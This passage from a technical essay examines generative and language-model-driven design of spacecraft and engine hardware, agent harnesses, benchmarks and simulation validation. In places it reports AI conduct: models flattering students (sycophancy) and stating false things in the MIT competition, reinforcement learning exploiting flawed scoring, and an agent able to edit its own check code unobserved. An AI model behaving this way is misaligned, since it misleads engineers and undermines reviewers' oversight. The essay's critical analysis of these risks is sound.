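EXCITE made a test balloon flight from New Mexico on 31 August 2024. The flight reached 130,000 feet (about 40 km) and ended safely after a little over ten hours (NASA, 2024). Rehm and colleagues cite McClelland for the design of the transfer box, which joins the cold receiver to the telescope and is probably the titanium mount. They were preparing for a longer Antarctic flight in February 2026. Shabram and colleagues count more than 60 applications of the method at NASA, and the agency lists Mars Sample Return among the missions that adopted parts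 designed this way. Adopted parts have not necessarily flown, however, and a balloon flight is much gentler than a rocket launch.

### The ST5 antenna

Topology optimisation depends on knowing how a small change in each cell affects the result. Evolutionary search needs only a score for each complete design, so it suits problems where it is hard to calculate which changes would improve the design. However, it requires a very large number of simulations.

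NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission consisted of three 25 kg satellites that measured the effects of solar activity on the Earth's magnetosphere. Each needed small antennas that sent and received well over a wide range of directions. A contractor designed one antenna by conventional methods, while Linden, Hornby and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to design another made of bent wire.

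Each candidate was a set of instructions for building an antenna. One instruction, "forward", added a length of wire, and three others rotated the building direction about the x, y or z axis. Every antenna began with a 4 mm wire, and the instructions then built one arm. The program copied that arm three times, at 90° intervals, to complete the antenna. Changing one number in the instructions bent or lengthened a piece of wire, and exchanging instructions between two good antennas produced new candidates that resembled both.

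A simulator then calculated how each antenna would perform, and the program combined the results into a score:

F = VSWR score × gain error × gain outliers

The best antenna had the lowest F. The voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR) shows how much power the antenna reflects instead of radiating. A value of 1 means no reflection, and the limit of 1.2 at the transmitting frequency corresponds to less than 1% of the power being reflected. Gain measures how strongly the antenna radiates in a given direction, and the program sampled it every 5°. The outlier term counted directions in which the gain fell below the minimum. The team also stopped rewarding VSWR improvements below 1.1, so that the search would not keep optimising a value that was already good enough.

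The first winning antenna, which had four arms, met its requirements and was going through flight qualification when NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit. The satellites now also needed some signal in directions close to the antenna's axis. The design no longer suited the mission, because its symmetry made the arms' contributions cancel along the axis, leaving no signal there.

The team switched to a single arm and changed the scoring. They also banned branching wires, because branched antennas had proved difficult to build accurately and the original score did not account for this difficulty. Within a month they had a new antenna, which SpaceNews compared to a bent paperclip. Tests in a radio-absorbing chamber at Goddard confirmed that it met the requirements.

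On a mock-up of the satellite, two of the contractor's antennas achieved an efficiency of 38%, two evolved ones achieved 93%, and one of each achieved 80%. *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden, 2008) more cautiously calls the evolved and hand-designed antennas comparable in performance. The evolved design also took less work, about three person-months compared with five for the contractor's. Three copies of the evolved antenna flew from 22 March to 30 June 2006 and were the first evolved hardware in space.

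Derek Linden told Microwave Journal that such antennas "have nearly always worked as predicted by simulation" when first built. Antennas are a favourable case because the physics of a wire in a radio field is well understood, though a search can still exploit errors in a simulator. They are also unusually easy to verify, because engineers can use a test chamber to measure an antenna in almost every direction and at every frequency it will use. Engineers can't test a rocket engine as thoroughly, because each condition requires another firing.

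### Eighty designs for a CubeSat chassis

Chahid, Aretos and colleagues (2026) were less enthusiastic about Fusion 360, the software McClelland used, after a more recent trial described in *Exploring generative design AI tools for astronomical instrumentation*. They used it to redesign the chassis of a CubeSat, a small satellite of standard dimensions, that would carry a telescope with unfolding mirrors. They set it to find the stiffest chassis under 1.5 kg with a lowest natural frequency of at least 100 Hz.

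The software produced more than 80 designs in under two hours by working through combinations of three aluminium alloys, the matching manufacturing methods and different limits on bending. All of them met the frequency requirement, but one of the printable designs broke the team's overhang limit. The team attributed this to fixed surfaces and forbidden zones that left too little room for a solution.

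Chahid and colleagues judged the results "far from being ready for manufacturing". For example, a milled part needs features that a machine can grip, and a printed part needs a plan for its supports. An engineer also had to choose one of the 80 designs, refine it and repeat the stress analysis. The team found the set-up so slow that the method is worthwhile mainly for critical, expensive parts.

This is hard to reconcile with McClelland's parts, which are ready to fabricate in as little as two hours. The simplest explanation is that a chassis with dozens of attachments is harder to design than a bracket with seven bolts. Goddard also has a written guide to choices its engineers have already settled, down to the clearance around a washer, which a newcomer has to work out. If so, some of the tenfold saving comes from engineers' earlier experience, much as Noyron's speed does.

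The team also calls the tool a black box, mainly because Autodesk keeps its algorithm secret. A reviewer can't check which method it used or whether it stopped early. An engineer can still check a finished bracket with an independent stress analysis, which doesn't depend on how the software found the shape. The secrecy matters more when the search fails, because the engineer can't tell whether the requirements conflict or the software missed a solution.

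### The load that nobody entered

An independent analysis won't find a missing load if it uses the same incomplete list of loads. Imagine a bracket that holds a small instrument 100 mm out from a wall. Four round aluminium struts, each 4 mm thick, run from the instrument back to the wall at 45°, one upwards, one downwards, one to the left and one to the right. The engineer enters a single downward load of 300 newtons (N).

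The upper strut is in tension and the lower one in compression. Each carries a force of 300/√2 ≈ 212 N, at a stress of 17 MPa. The instrument moves downwards, at right angles to the side struts, so they hardly change length and contribute almost nothing to UᵀKU. The software therefore moves metal from the side struts to the upper and lower ones, which become 5.7 mm thick. Their stress falls to 8 MPa, and the bracket is twice as stiff for the same mass.

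Then a technician knocks the instrument sideways with a force of 100 N, a third of the design load. The two remaining struts can resist only by bending. If they share the force equally, the bending moment where each meets the wall is 50 N × 141 mm ≈ 7,100 N·mm, and the stress is

σ = 32M / (πd³) ≈ 400 MPa

A rigid joint at the instrument would reduce the stress to about 320 MPa. A common aluminium alloy, 6061-T6, bends permanently at about 275 MPa, so the bracket fails either way. With the side struts in place, the same knock would have caused a stress of about 6 MPa.

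A human designer would probably have kept the side struts without calculating anything, because a bracket with no sideways support looks wrong. The search removed them because the requirements didn't include any sideways force. If the engineer adds that force as a second load, the same software keeps the struts, but it is hard to know that the list of loads is complete.

McClelland argues that evolved structures add no risk and may reduce it, since their stresses are lower and engineers check them with the usual analysis, inspection and tests. The argument holds for the listed loads. But in the example, the optimised bracket has half the original's stress under the listed load because it lost its protection against the unlisted one. McClelland also told NASA that "the algorithms do need a human eye" because they sometimes make structures too thin.

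His guide deals with much of this. It calls for a separate load case along each axis and mentions an astronaut's kick as another possible case. It recommends spare mounting holes because someone will often need to attach an unplanned cable or thermal blanket. It also warns that when one component is more than ten times heavier than another, the software sometimes leaves the lighter one's mounting unconnected to the rest of the part. This happens even though the engineer entered the load, because it was too small for the software to add metal to support it.

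Buckling is harder to guard against by listing more loads. The guide notes that reversing a load makes no difference to the calculation. This is true of stiffness, but a thin strut that can take a pull may buckle under an equal push. The guide says only that finished designs generally pass a later buckling check, so the check is worth doing every time.

The list also has to change when the part's use does. For early design work on parts that will fly on a rocket, the guide's table gives about 65 g in any direction for something as heavy as the EXCITE bracket and its mirror. The balloon bracket's requirement was 3 g sideways. Some of the metal that the search removed for the balloon might be essential on a rocket, so similarity to a part that has already flown on a balloon is weak evidence that a design will survive launch. Chahid and colleagues entered only gravity and the weight of the payload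 as loads, although they note that the chassis must keep its mirrors aligned through launch and changes of temperature. Those loads are reasonable for an early concept, but none of the 80 designs has yet been designed for launch.

A thrust chamber has to withstand more kinds of load than any of these parts. Its wall is subject to pressure, vibration, a steep temperature difference between its two faces and, on many engines, the forces of swivelling to steer. The worst combination may come in the first second after ignition, so a search that included only the steady burn could thin metal that the engine needs to survive starting.

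## Language models as engine designers

In the bracket example, the search software used only the load that the engineer had entered. A language model could in principle suggest the load the engineer left out, because its training text includes textbooks, design guides and accident reports. It can also run rule-based programs and searches, and use the results to choose its next calculation. Evidence on whether this produces good engines is limited, consisting mainly of one simulated thrust chamber, a benchmark of simulated flights, four printed rockets and a student competition to build a jet engine.

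### How an engineering agent works

A language model only produces text, so to run a simulation it writes a request that names a program and gives the inputs. A surrounding program, which *Rocketsmith* (Pak, Barkley and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model then writes its next request, and the cycle continues until the model finishes the task or reaches a limit.

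Suppose an agent is designing cooling channels for a wall that must stay below 850 K. It runs a heat calculation for 20 channels and gets a wall temperature of 900 K. The agent might try 26 channels next, find that the coolant loses too much pressure, and then make the channels deeper. An engineer would use the same software in much the same way.

This arrangement keeps the arithmetic away from the language model, which can state wrong numbers fluently. The model can still choose the wrong program, enter an outdated value or leave out a check. A reviewer therefore has to check which calculations the agent ran and with which inputs, as well as the answers.

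Design revisions can be quick and cheap. *Physics-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes an agent that designs load-bearing parts and checks them with finite element analysis. An average revision took 29 seconds and cost between 2 and 20 US cents in model fees, depending on whether the agent used Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5. Simulating burning propellants takes much longer, so an agent that designs engines has to rule out most candidates with quicker calculations.

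### RocketAgent's thrust chamber

The agent in *RocketAgent* ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol model inside Codex, the company's coding program. The researchers asked it for a chamber that burns liquid oxygen and kerosene and produces 500 N of thrust, one-fortieth that of LEAP 71's methane engines. The agent proposed operating conditions, and a person confirmed them before any calculation began. The agreed design had a chamber pressure of 1.0 megapascal (10 bar), a conical nozzle, regenerative cooling and a copper-alloy wall.

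The same person approved one change in advance. If the agent found no workable cooling layout, it could switch to a mixture richer in fuel, provided it kept the chamber pressure the same.

The agent first ran RocketCEA, which is based on a NASA program for combustion chemistry, to find the mixture with the highest specific impulse. It then searched for a cooling channel layout with a genetic algorithm, a method related to the evolutionary search that produced the ST5 antenna. The search varied the wall thickness, the number of channels (between 16 and 34), and their widths, depths and angle. A second program, RPA, calculated the temperatures and pressure losses for each layout.

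A layout counted as feasible only if it met every limit. The wall could be no hotter than 850 K. The kerosene could be no hotter than 399 K, because overheated kerosene leaves deposits that clog the channels. Each channel had to be at least 1 mm wide and 1 mm deep so that it could be manufactured. The pressure loss had to stay within a set limit, and the allowable stress had to be at least 1.5 times the calculated stress.

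None of the 74 layouts in the first search met all the limits. As the researchers acknowledge, this doesn't prove that no layout could, because 74 trials are a small sample when seven dimensions can vary. The agent then changed the mixture to 1.09 parts of oxygen to one of kerosene, which it had been permitted in advance to do, and 8 of 70 layouts were feasible.

The richer mixture keeps the chamber wall cooler in two ways. Kerosene needs about 3.4 parts of oxygen to burn completely, so at a ratio of 1.09 much of the fuel burns only partly and the gas is cooler. The kerosene is also the coolant, and by a textbook estimate about twice as much of it flows through the channels as at the mixture ratio that gives peak performance. However, the richer mixture also reduces the specific impulse to 180 seconds, about a fifth less than the roughly 230 these propellants could reach at this pressure.

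An experienced designer might have tried a less drastic remedy, such as spraying a thin film of fuel along the wall. The cooling model in this run did not include film cooling, so the agent used the one fallback that a person had already approved, which a fixed script could also have done.

The agent did better with one of its own mistakes, which was to pair a set of temperatures with the wrong candidate's geometry. The stress program still reported a pass, but the agent found the mismatch when it inspected the files, corrected it and repeated the calculation. A script would have caught the mismatch only if its programmer had foreseen the problem. The agent also had a database of earlier designs. It took a mixture ratio of 1.65 from one of them as a starting point, and new calculations led to 1.09.

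The selected layout has 32 channels. Its hottest point is at 725 K, and the fuel loses 0.22 MPa of pressure as it flows through. Another feasible layout runs cooler but has a much larger pressure loss.

### The checks and the rejected injector

The agent designed two injectors, one with four spray elements and one with five. Each element spins its propellants so that they leave as a hollow cone. To search quickly, the agent predicted the spray angle and pressure drops with a surrogate model, a fast approximation that the researchers had fitted to 549 simulations of water flowing through similar injectors. PicoGK, LEAP 71's geometry software, then turned the results into complete chambers.

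Both designs had to pass three simulations in a fixed order, and a design that failed one went no further. DeepFlame simulated the spray from one element, Fluent simulated the burning gas and the division of oxygen between elements, and Abaqus simulated the stress in the plate that holds the injector.

| Check | Limit | Four elements | Five elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spray angle and pressure drops: largest difference from the surrogate's prediction | at most 5% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
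| Chamber pressure, thrust and efficiency: largest difference from the design values | under 10% | 5.7% | 7.9% |
| Typical variation in oxygen flow between elements | at most 5% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Largest departure of one element from the average oxygen flow | at most 5% | 3.1% | 6.5% |
| Strength of the top plate divided by its peak stress | at least 1.2 | 1.38 | not run |

The five-element injector failed because it divided the oxygen too unevenly. This was a sensible reason to reject it, since uneven mixing can damage the wall. The agent stopped work on it before the stress simulation, and the four-element design became the final choice.

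The winning design's pass is less secure than it looks in the table. Its spray angle is an average over ten moments in the simulation, and the software flagged three of them because it could not clearly locate the edge of the spray. Without those three, the difference from the prediction rises to 5.1%, above the limit. The researchers had chosen to use all ten, so the design passed. This check compares the surrogate, a quick approximation, with a slower simulation, so a failure would suggest a problem with the surrogate more than with the injector.

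The second check is too loose to show that the chamber meets its requirement. The simulated thrust of 472 N is within 10% of 500 N but still below it. Part of the shortfall seems to come from a sizing error like the one in the 20 kN example. Pressure times throat area, divided by propellant flow, is about 1,440 m/s for the design values, but RocketCEA gives only about 1,400 m/s for this mixture. With that throat and flow, the pressure could reach only 0.97 MPa even with ideal combustion. The mismatch probably arose because the flow came from RocketCEA and the throat size from RPA, which use slightly different assumptions. An engineer could easily correct the error, but no check in the sequence was strict enough to catch it.

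The simulations did not test some parts of the design. Fluent calculated how the oxygen divides between the elements, but the researchers set the fuel flow by hand, so an uneven fuel supply would not have shown up. They also set the fuel spray's half-angle to 30°, although the water simulation of the injector had produced about 42°. They explain, correctly, that burning propellants spread differently from water, but the combustion result still doesn't test the spray that this injector would make. They analyzed only the top plate in Abaqus and used a simpler formula for the chamber wall.

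Nobody has built the chamber, and all the evidence comes from simulation. *RocketAgent* lists the questions this leaves open: ignition and shutdown, combustion stability, the propellant supply, wear over repeated firings, and manufacture. Combustion stability is probably the most serious of these, because the Fluent calculation assumed a steady flow, so it could not show the pressure oscillations that can destroy engines.

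### Where engineers had to approve

The system's rules required people to authorise changes to the requirements, the accepted simulation models and the safety limits, and to approve expensive simulations and the final selection. Otherwise, the agent worked alone for long stretches. Between the first request and its first full report, it received only one further message, which confirmed the operating conditions and allowed the richer mixture.

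Ordinary code applied the numerical limits, so the language model could not override a failed check. Other code tracked which results depended on which inputs. In a test, the researchers changed the mixture ratio from 1.09 to 1.095, and the system marked 24 files across 11 stages as out of date. It also blocked an old geometry file from reaching the stress program. When the researchers turned this protection off, the old file went through.

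This arrangement helps a reviewer, who can examine the limits without understanding the model. However, the agent could also edit code and configuration files. The system logged the changes the agent requested to the code linking it to the engineering programs, but a reviewer would still need to confirm that the limits were the same at the end of the run as at the start.

The researchers estimated the model's fees for the run at about 33 yuan, against 210 yuan for three hours of an engineer's time. These estimates use assumed prices and hours, and they leave out the simulations, the supervision and the work of building the system. A more basic limitation is that this was one design run, with no comparison to an engineer or a fixed script. It shows that an agent can complete such a job, but not how often it would succeed.

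### Four language models against one expert

Simonds (2025), in *LLMs for Engineering*, did compare language models with a person, though on an easier problem. Each designed a whole hobby rocket, choosing a solid-fuel motor from a list of commercial ones, as well as the body, nose, fins, parachutes and launch angle. The flight simulator RocketPy returned the results. One goal was to reach 3,048 metres (10,000 feet), and the other was to land on a target 5.65 km away.

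The human was one person with several years' experience in university rocketry competitions, who had ten attempts at each task. The general-purpose models were Claude 3.7, o1, DeepSeek v3 and GPT-4o. Scores ranged from 0 to 100.

On the altitude task, the best models, Claude 3.7 and o1, scored 63 and 64 with their first designs, while the expert scored 44. But the expert learned faster and reached 76.6 by the fifth attempt, while Claude 3.7 levelled off at 75.7 even with thirty attempts. The gap was much wider on the landing task, where the expert's best score was 91.6 and o1's was 71.8. Simonds concluded that the models knew a good deal of engineering but were poor at using simulation results to improve a design.

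Simonds then trained a much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The model proposed designs, the simulator scored them, and the training made high-scoring choices more likely. The model scored far below the large models before training but beat the expert afterwards, with 80.0 on altitude and 95.6 on landing. Its best rocket landed within 12 metres of the target.

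This is impressive for such a small model, but the comparison was uneven. The trained model needed about 3,000 simulated flights to overtake an expert who had ten, and keeping the best of thousands favours designs that perform better in the simulator than they would in reality. The task description also included the simulated wind. A real rocket descending by parachute in changing wind would be unlikely to land within 12 metres of its target.

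On the altitude task, the scoring also allowed a cheap rocket that broke up in flight to outscore an expensive one that survived, because breaking up lost 10 points while cost was worth up to 15. A designer working to real requirements would have to reject the one that broke up. Reinforcement learning will exploit such a mistake in the scoring more thoroughly than a person would.

All these models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The uneven contest and flawed scoring would be problems with any model.

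### Four printed rockets

Pak and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, took Simonds's result as a reason to leave numerical work to ordinary software. Their system, RocketSmith, runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They don't give the model version. The agent designs a rocket in the flight simulator OpenRocket, writes code that generates the parts, estimates their weight with a 3D printing program, and updates the simulation with the new weights. Like Simonds's designers, it uses off-the-shelf motors, so it designs rockets but not engines.

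One of its main checks is stability, calculated as

stability = (x_CG − x_CP) / d

where x_CG is the distance from the nose to the centre of gravity, x_CP the distance to the point where the air's sideways forces act on average, and d the body's diameter. If the result is too small, the rocket may tumble. If it is too large, the rocket turns into the wind. The team wanted a value between 1 and 1.25, and the four finished rockets came out slightly or well above that, at 1.26 to 1.63.

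People did a fair amount of the work. They guided the agent through many revisions (one rocket was version 38). They designed the electronics covers and a motor retainer by hand, prepared the final print files and filled cracks in the plastic with epoxy. A range safety officer from the Tripoli Rocketry Association, a hobby organisation that certifies fliers, then inspected each rocket, and the team made the changes the officer asked for.

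All four rockets flew on 3 May 2026 and had stable launches. The two that carried altimeters reached 276 metres against a predicted 339, and 479 metres against a predicted 570. Pak and colleagues describe this as consistency between simulation and experiment, which is generous, since the rockets fell short by 19% and 16%. Their top speeds were also 17% and 20% below the predictions, which suggests that the simulation underestimated drag or weight, or overestimated the motors' thrust.

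Parachute deployment went wrong on two rockets. On the first, the charge that releases the parachute fired about four seconds late, when the rocket was already falling fast. The jolt tore the body apart, and the lower half fell freely. The team blames the motor's delay setting, which is adjusted by hand. On the second, the parachute section never separated, and the rocket hit the ground at high speed. It was the only rocket held together by shear pins, which are meant to snap when the charge fires. The pins may have been too strong for the charge, although Pak and colleagues don't identify a cause.

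The other two landed fit to fly again, but one came down in a tree and split as people cut it free. The rocket that performed best also had the most human design work. The agent's stability checks were therefore good enough for a straight flight, but they covered much less of what happens after the parachute charge fires.

### The JARVIS Challenge

In spring 2026, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held the JARVIS Challenge, a competition in which students used language models to help them design and build a jet engine. MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?* reports that 31 undergraduates formed seven teams. Some teams had only first-year students, and others had mostly students near graduation. Many of the participants had never seen the inside of a gas turbine.

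The target was a small engine with a single shaft joining its compressor and turbine. It had to burn Jet-A, the standard airliner fuel, produce 50 to 100 pounds of thrust (about 220 to 440 N) and complete five runs of 60 seconds. The organisers gave the teams four weeks. According to a caption in MIT News' *Can AI build a jet engine?* (2026), this covered designing the engine, plus building and testing a small-scale combustor. Two teams went on to test full engines by the end of May.

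Students had almost unlimited use of Claude and ChatGPT through an MIT service called Parley, though MIT doesn't say which versions. The organisers could see the prompts and what each one cost. Teams used the models to summarise textbooks, learn design software, compare engine layouts, build spreadsheets and find suppliers. One team set up an agent as its project manager.

The models' limits appeared in the second week, when the teams moved from broad choices to detailed drawings. MIT AeroAstro names three problems: the models stated false things with confidence (hallucination), tended to agree with the user (sycophancy), and lacked physical understanding. These problems slowed the teams down and weakened their trust in the models.

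Sycophancy is particularly harmful in design work because engineers rely on colleagues to object. If a student suggests a gap that is too small and the model praises the choice, the student is worse off than with no review. Beginners are also the least able to notice the mistake. Elizabeth Tupaj, a member of the winning team, said that nobody can rely on a design once its engineer has lost track of it and left the decisions to the AI.

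The students also had difficulty with suppliers. The models found companies that had no relationship with them and no interest in their deadline. Only companies that team members already knew delivered.

One team withdrew in the first week, and three reached the final. Only one finalist, Fast and Fractured, lit its small combustor on the first attempt. Its members had no gas turbine experience and had relied heavily on AI to compare designs. After weeks of supplier delays, they tested a full engine, but the rotor rubbed against the casing and seized.

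MIT doesn't give the cause, which could be an error in the design, a part made slightly too large, or a mistake in assembly. The gap between blades and casing is hard to get right because it has to be small for efficiency, but the parts grow as they heat up. A nickel-alloy turbine wheel 100 mm across, for example, grows by about 0.8 mm when heated by 600 °C, which closes the gap by 0.4 mm on each side unless the casing expands too.

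The winning team, 811 Crew, had resisted using AI throughout. Its members included mechanical engineers with workshop experience and aerospace students who had taken courses in gas turbine design. Their engine started, switched to Jet-A and produced net thrust, but MIT gives no thrust figure and doesn't say whether the engine completed the five runs.

The competition doesn't establish either that AI makes engineers worse or that it "can substantially accelerate" such work, as the organisers claim. Only seven teams took part, nobody randomly assigned them to use or avoid AI, and the team that used it least in the final also knew the most about engines. Professor Zachary Cordero, one of the organisers, said that performance "correlated strongly with year in school". There was also no comparison group of similar teams working without AI, so we can't tell whether AI made the work faster.

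The students' accounts of where the models failed are more informative than the ranking. They are consistent with Professor Andreea Bobu's observation that the fastest team in the sprint was experienced and also relied heavily on AI. Zolti Spakovszky, director of MIT's Gas Turbine Laboratory, said that manufacturing, rather than design or analysis, determined how fast the work went. Manufacturing was also the bottleneck for NASA's brackets once software had shortened the design work.

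### Benchmarks for hardware design

Unlike a student competition, a benchmark can give many models the same task, but its scoring method can miss serious defects. BenchCAD contains 17,900 mechanical parts and compares a model's shape with the correct one by dividing the volume they share by the volume that at least one of them fills. If the correct part is a 100 × 50 × 10 mm plate with one 5 mm bolt hole, a model that leaves out the hole still scores 99.6%, even though the plate can't be bolted down. A blocked cooling channel would also barely change the score of an engine wall.

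Newer benchmarks test function more directly. *CADEngBench* (2026) checks whether a part responds correctly when a dimension changes, deforms as it should under load, and joins properly to other parts. Current models struggled with functional changes and precise assembly. In electronics, *EDA Bench* tests agents on 35 circuit-board tasks, because a board can look plausible and have valid files but still not work electrically.

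At the design-software company Autodesk, McCarthy and Perrett (2026) collected editing requests from professional designers and found that leading models were improving but "still aren't anywhere close to the level of human designer". Editing matters for engines because most engineering work changes an existing design. A model that fixes one feature while disturbing another creates more verification work.

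LuxoBench tests language models on a complete product, an interactive desk lamp. Its creator, Christian Keil, asked GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6 to help build one. In *Superhuman Hardware Design Is The Easy Part*, an essay for the venture capital firm a16z, Keil (2026) judged that the models alone were "still not quite ready for primetime hardware engineering". Keil expects them to surpass human hardware designers soon, citing steady gains on LuxoBench and two other benchmarks, CAD Arena and EE Bench. That forecast may well be right about drawings, but Keil argues that making and measuring the physical parts will still be difficult.

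Agents also get diminishing returns from revision. The research group Einsia runs Frontier-Eng, a set of 47 engineering tasks in which an agent repeatedly revises a design and a fixed program scores each version. In its runs with the model GPT-OSS-120B, the chance of an improvement at step t fell roughly as 1/t. At that rate, an agent would find about as many improvements between steps 10 and 100 as in its first 10 steps. Einsia also found that one long series of revisions beat several short ones. Simonds likewise found that models did better by revising a design than by picking the best of ten fresh ones. Long series are practical for a bracket that a computer can analyse in seconds. A combustion chamber takes longer to analyse, so designers have more reason to use surrogates and simplified simulations, and the quality of the final design depends on how accurate those are.

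## What a passed simulation shows

The first evidence that a design will work usually comes from a simulation, whether a person or a machine proposed it. Suppose a simulation predicts that the hottest point of a chamber wall will reach 830 K, and the limit is 850 K. This result supports the design only if the computer solved the equations accurately, the equations describe the real physics, and they still do so for this shape. Engineers can check the accuracy of the solution without physical tests, but they need measurements to check the equations, and there are none for a shape that has never been built.

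### Solving the equations accurately

Simulations of heat and flow work with small cells, as the bracket analyses do, and the result always differs somewhat from reality. Yeo (2020), in *A Summary of Industrial Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, a guide for wind engineers, defines the sources of the difference, which add up to

computed − real = δ_model + δ_h + δ_it

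Here δ_model is the error in the equations, and δ_h is the error from using cells and time steps of finite size. The last term, δ_it, is the error from rounding and from stopping the calculation before it has fully settled. Programming bugs and typing mistakes add further error. Of the numerical errors, δ_h is usually the largest and the hardest to estimate.

Engineers estimate the error caused by cell size by repeating the calculation with smaller cells. Suppose the hottest point comes out at 800 K with cells 0.4 mm wide, 824 K at 0.2 mm and 830 K at 0.1 mm. The result rose by 24 K and then by a quarter as much, 6 K. If each further halving also cuts the change to a quarter, the remaining changes are 1.5 K, 0.4 K and so on, which add up to 2 K, so the exact solution of the equations is about 832 K. If the changes had been 24 K and then 20 K, the cells would still be too large for the result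 to be trusted.

The error from the mesh changes with the shape of the design, so checking the mesh on one candidate isn't enough to validate it for the others. A mesh with ten cells across a 1 mm channel has only four across a 0.4 mm channel that the search finds later. Someone with hundreds of candidates will still be tempted to check only one, because halving the cell size in three dimensions means eight times as many cells.

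A finer mesh won't reveal a bug in the code, so programmers test the code on a problem with a known answer. Real flows rarely have known answers, so programmers make up a problem that does. They choose a temperature pattern, work out what heat source would produce it, and check whether the code reproduces the pattern from that source. Yeo passes on the advice that users should also run such tests themselves, because a software company's tests may not cover the user's application.

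A simulation can solve its equations perfectly and still be inaccurate, because the equations may be wrong. NASA (2026), in the handbook to its simulation standard, warns that a settled result is "no guarantee that the model meets accuracy requirements". In the example, refinement showed only that the equations lead to 832 K, so the real wall could still be at 900 K.

### Comparing the result with measurements

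The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a method for measuring the error in the equations. It appears in ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), or V&V 20 for short. An engineer simulates an experiment that someone has actually run, and subtracts the measured value D from the simulated value S:

E = S − D

This difference contains the model's error, but also the effects of the mesh, of uncertain inputs such as the metal's conductivity, and of the measurement itself. If these other effects are independent, their uncertainties combine as

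u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

and the model's error probably lies within E ± u_val.

Suppose engineers have fired a similar chamber and measured 810 K where the simulation gives 770 K, so E is −40 K. With uncertainties of 3 K for the mesh, 15 K for the inputs and 10 K for the thermometer, u_val is 18 K. Doubling u_val, for about 95% confidence, puts the model's error between −77 and −3 K, so the simulation almost certainly underestimates the temperature. If its result for the new chamber is also 40 K too low, the wall there is at about 872 K, and the design that passed at 832 K fails.

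Eça, Dowding and Roache (2020), in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard*, point out that the procedure estimates an error and does not give a pass or fail. This matters because a more uncertain measurement makes agreement easier to reach. If the thermometer were uncertain by 60 K, u_val would be 62 K, and the same 40 K gap would look like agreement only because the experiment was too crude to find the error.

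A simulation can also match a test because its errors cancel. A coarse mesh might make the predicted temperature 30 K too low while a wrong heat-transfer formula makes it 30 K too high. On another shape the two errors probably won't cancel. NASA's handbook therefore tells engineers to check the code and the mesh before they compare anything with an experiment. It also warns that calibration, in which engineers adjust constants until the simulation fits the data, can improve the match in one case and worsen it in another.

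A V&V 20 comparison covers one quantity at one set of test conditions. ASME (2026), which now calls the standard VVUQ 20, lists a supplement that combines many comparisons, such as of temperatures at several places along a wall, into one overall assessment. Neither document gives a way to calculate the error on a different chamber, and V&V 20 leaves that to engineering judgment.

### Leaving the validated range

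NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024) has rules for using a simulation outside the range in which it was tested. The agency developed the first version partly in response to the investigation of the Space Shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003. Foam had struck the wing during launch, and engineers used a program called Crater to assess the possible damage to the heat tiles. One of their slides estimated the foam's volume at 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests the program was based on. Crater predicted that the foam could go through the tiles, but the engineers discounted this because the program had overestimated damage before. The foam was so far outside the tested range that they had no sound basis for accepting or rejecting the prediction.

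The standard requires engineers either to use a model within the range where they have validated it or to attach a warning to the results. The warning must state which limit they exceeded, by how much, and the likely consequences.

NASA also grades validation from 0 to 4. Level 1 requires only a sound concept. Level 2 requires a good match with measurements from a representative system, and level 3 requires measurements on the real system in a representative environment. Level 4 requires those measurements to span the full range of the real operating environment. The handbook gives level 4 to a model of shadows on the International Space Station's solar arrays, which analysts had compared with video and electrical readings from orbit. A more detailed simulation can replace measurements, but only if it has reached that level itself. NASA sets no minimum, so each project chooses a threshold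 and reports any shortfall.

Nobody has measured a new engine before it first fires, so on a strict reading of the standard its simulations can't get past level 2. But the standard lets the "real system" be anything from a single machine to a class of machines. A company could define its system as regeneratively cooled methane engines and claim level 3 for an aerospike based on tests of engines with bell nozzles. That claim assumes the aerospike behaves like the rest of the class, which is what a reviewer wants to find out.

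The range is also easier to state for some inputs than for others. An engineer can give a pressure range as "40 to 60 bar", but no single number describes how a channel bends, splits and merges. A generated design may therefore fall inside every stated range and still be unlike anything anyone has tested.

### Where the shape changes the physics

A detail as small as wall roughness can matter a lot in a printed cooling channel. Laser powder bed fusion leaves half-melted grains on the channel walls. For fast flow through a smooth channel 1 mm across, the textbook friction factor is about 0.018. With a roughness equivalent to sand grains of 0.03 mm, it is about 0.057, so the coolant loses about three times as much pressure. The roughness also improves heat transfer, though usually by less.

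Engineers normally find the equivalent grain size by pumping fluid through sample channels and working backwards from the pressure loss, because a microscope image doesn't give it directly. But the finish depends on the angle at which the printer builds a surface, and this angle keeps changing in a channel that winds around a throat, so straight samples are only a rough guide to such a channel.

A simulation can predict an engine's thrust well and still be wrong about whether its combustion is stable, because stability depends on timing. A pressure wave in the chamber grows if the propellants release extra heat when the pressure is high, and weakens if they release it when the pressure is low. In a chamber 10 cm across, a wave moving from side to side repeats about 7,000 times a second. Half a cycle lasts 0.07 milliseconds, so an error of that size in the predicted delay between injection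 and burning is enough to make a growing wave appear to weaken in the simulation. The delay depends on how the injector breaks the propellants into drops and how quickly these evaporate and mix. Engineers usually tune their models to injectors they have fired, and a new pattern of holes may have a different delay.

Start-up depends on what happens before conditions settle. In the 20 kN methane engine sized earlier, adding half a litre to the volume of the cooling channels would delay the fuel by about 0.12 seconds at full flow, and 0.7 kg of oxygen would enter the chamber in that time. If the propellants then ignite late, the pressure spike can burst the chamber. Software can calculate the channels' volume exactly, and an engineer can retime the valves. The fuel's arrival time is harder to predict because the first methane boils against warm metal, at a rate that depends on the channels'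 shape and finish.

### Picking the coolest of 100 designs

Even a simulation that is right on average gives misleading results when software uses it to choose among many candidates. Suppose a generator produces 100 cooling layouts, and that all of them would really reach the same peak wall temperature T. The simulation gives layout i the score

Sᵢ = T + eᵢ

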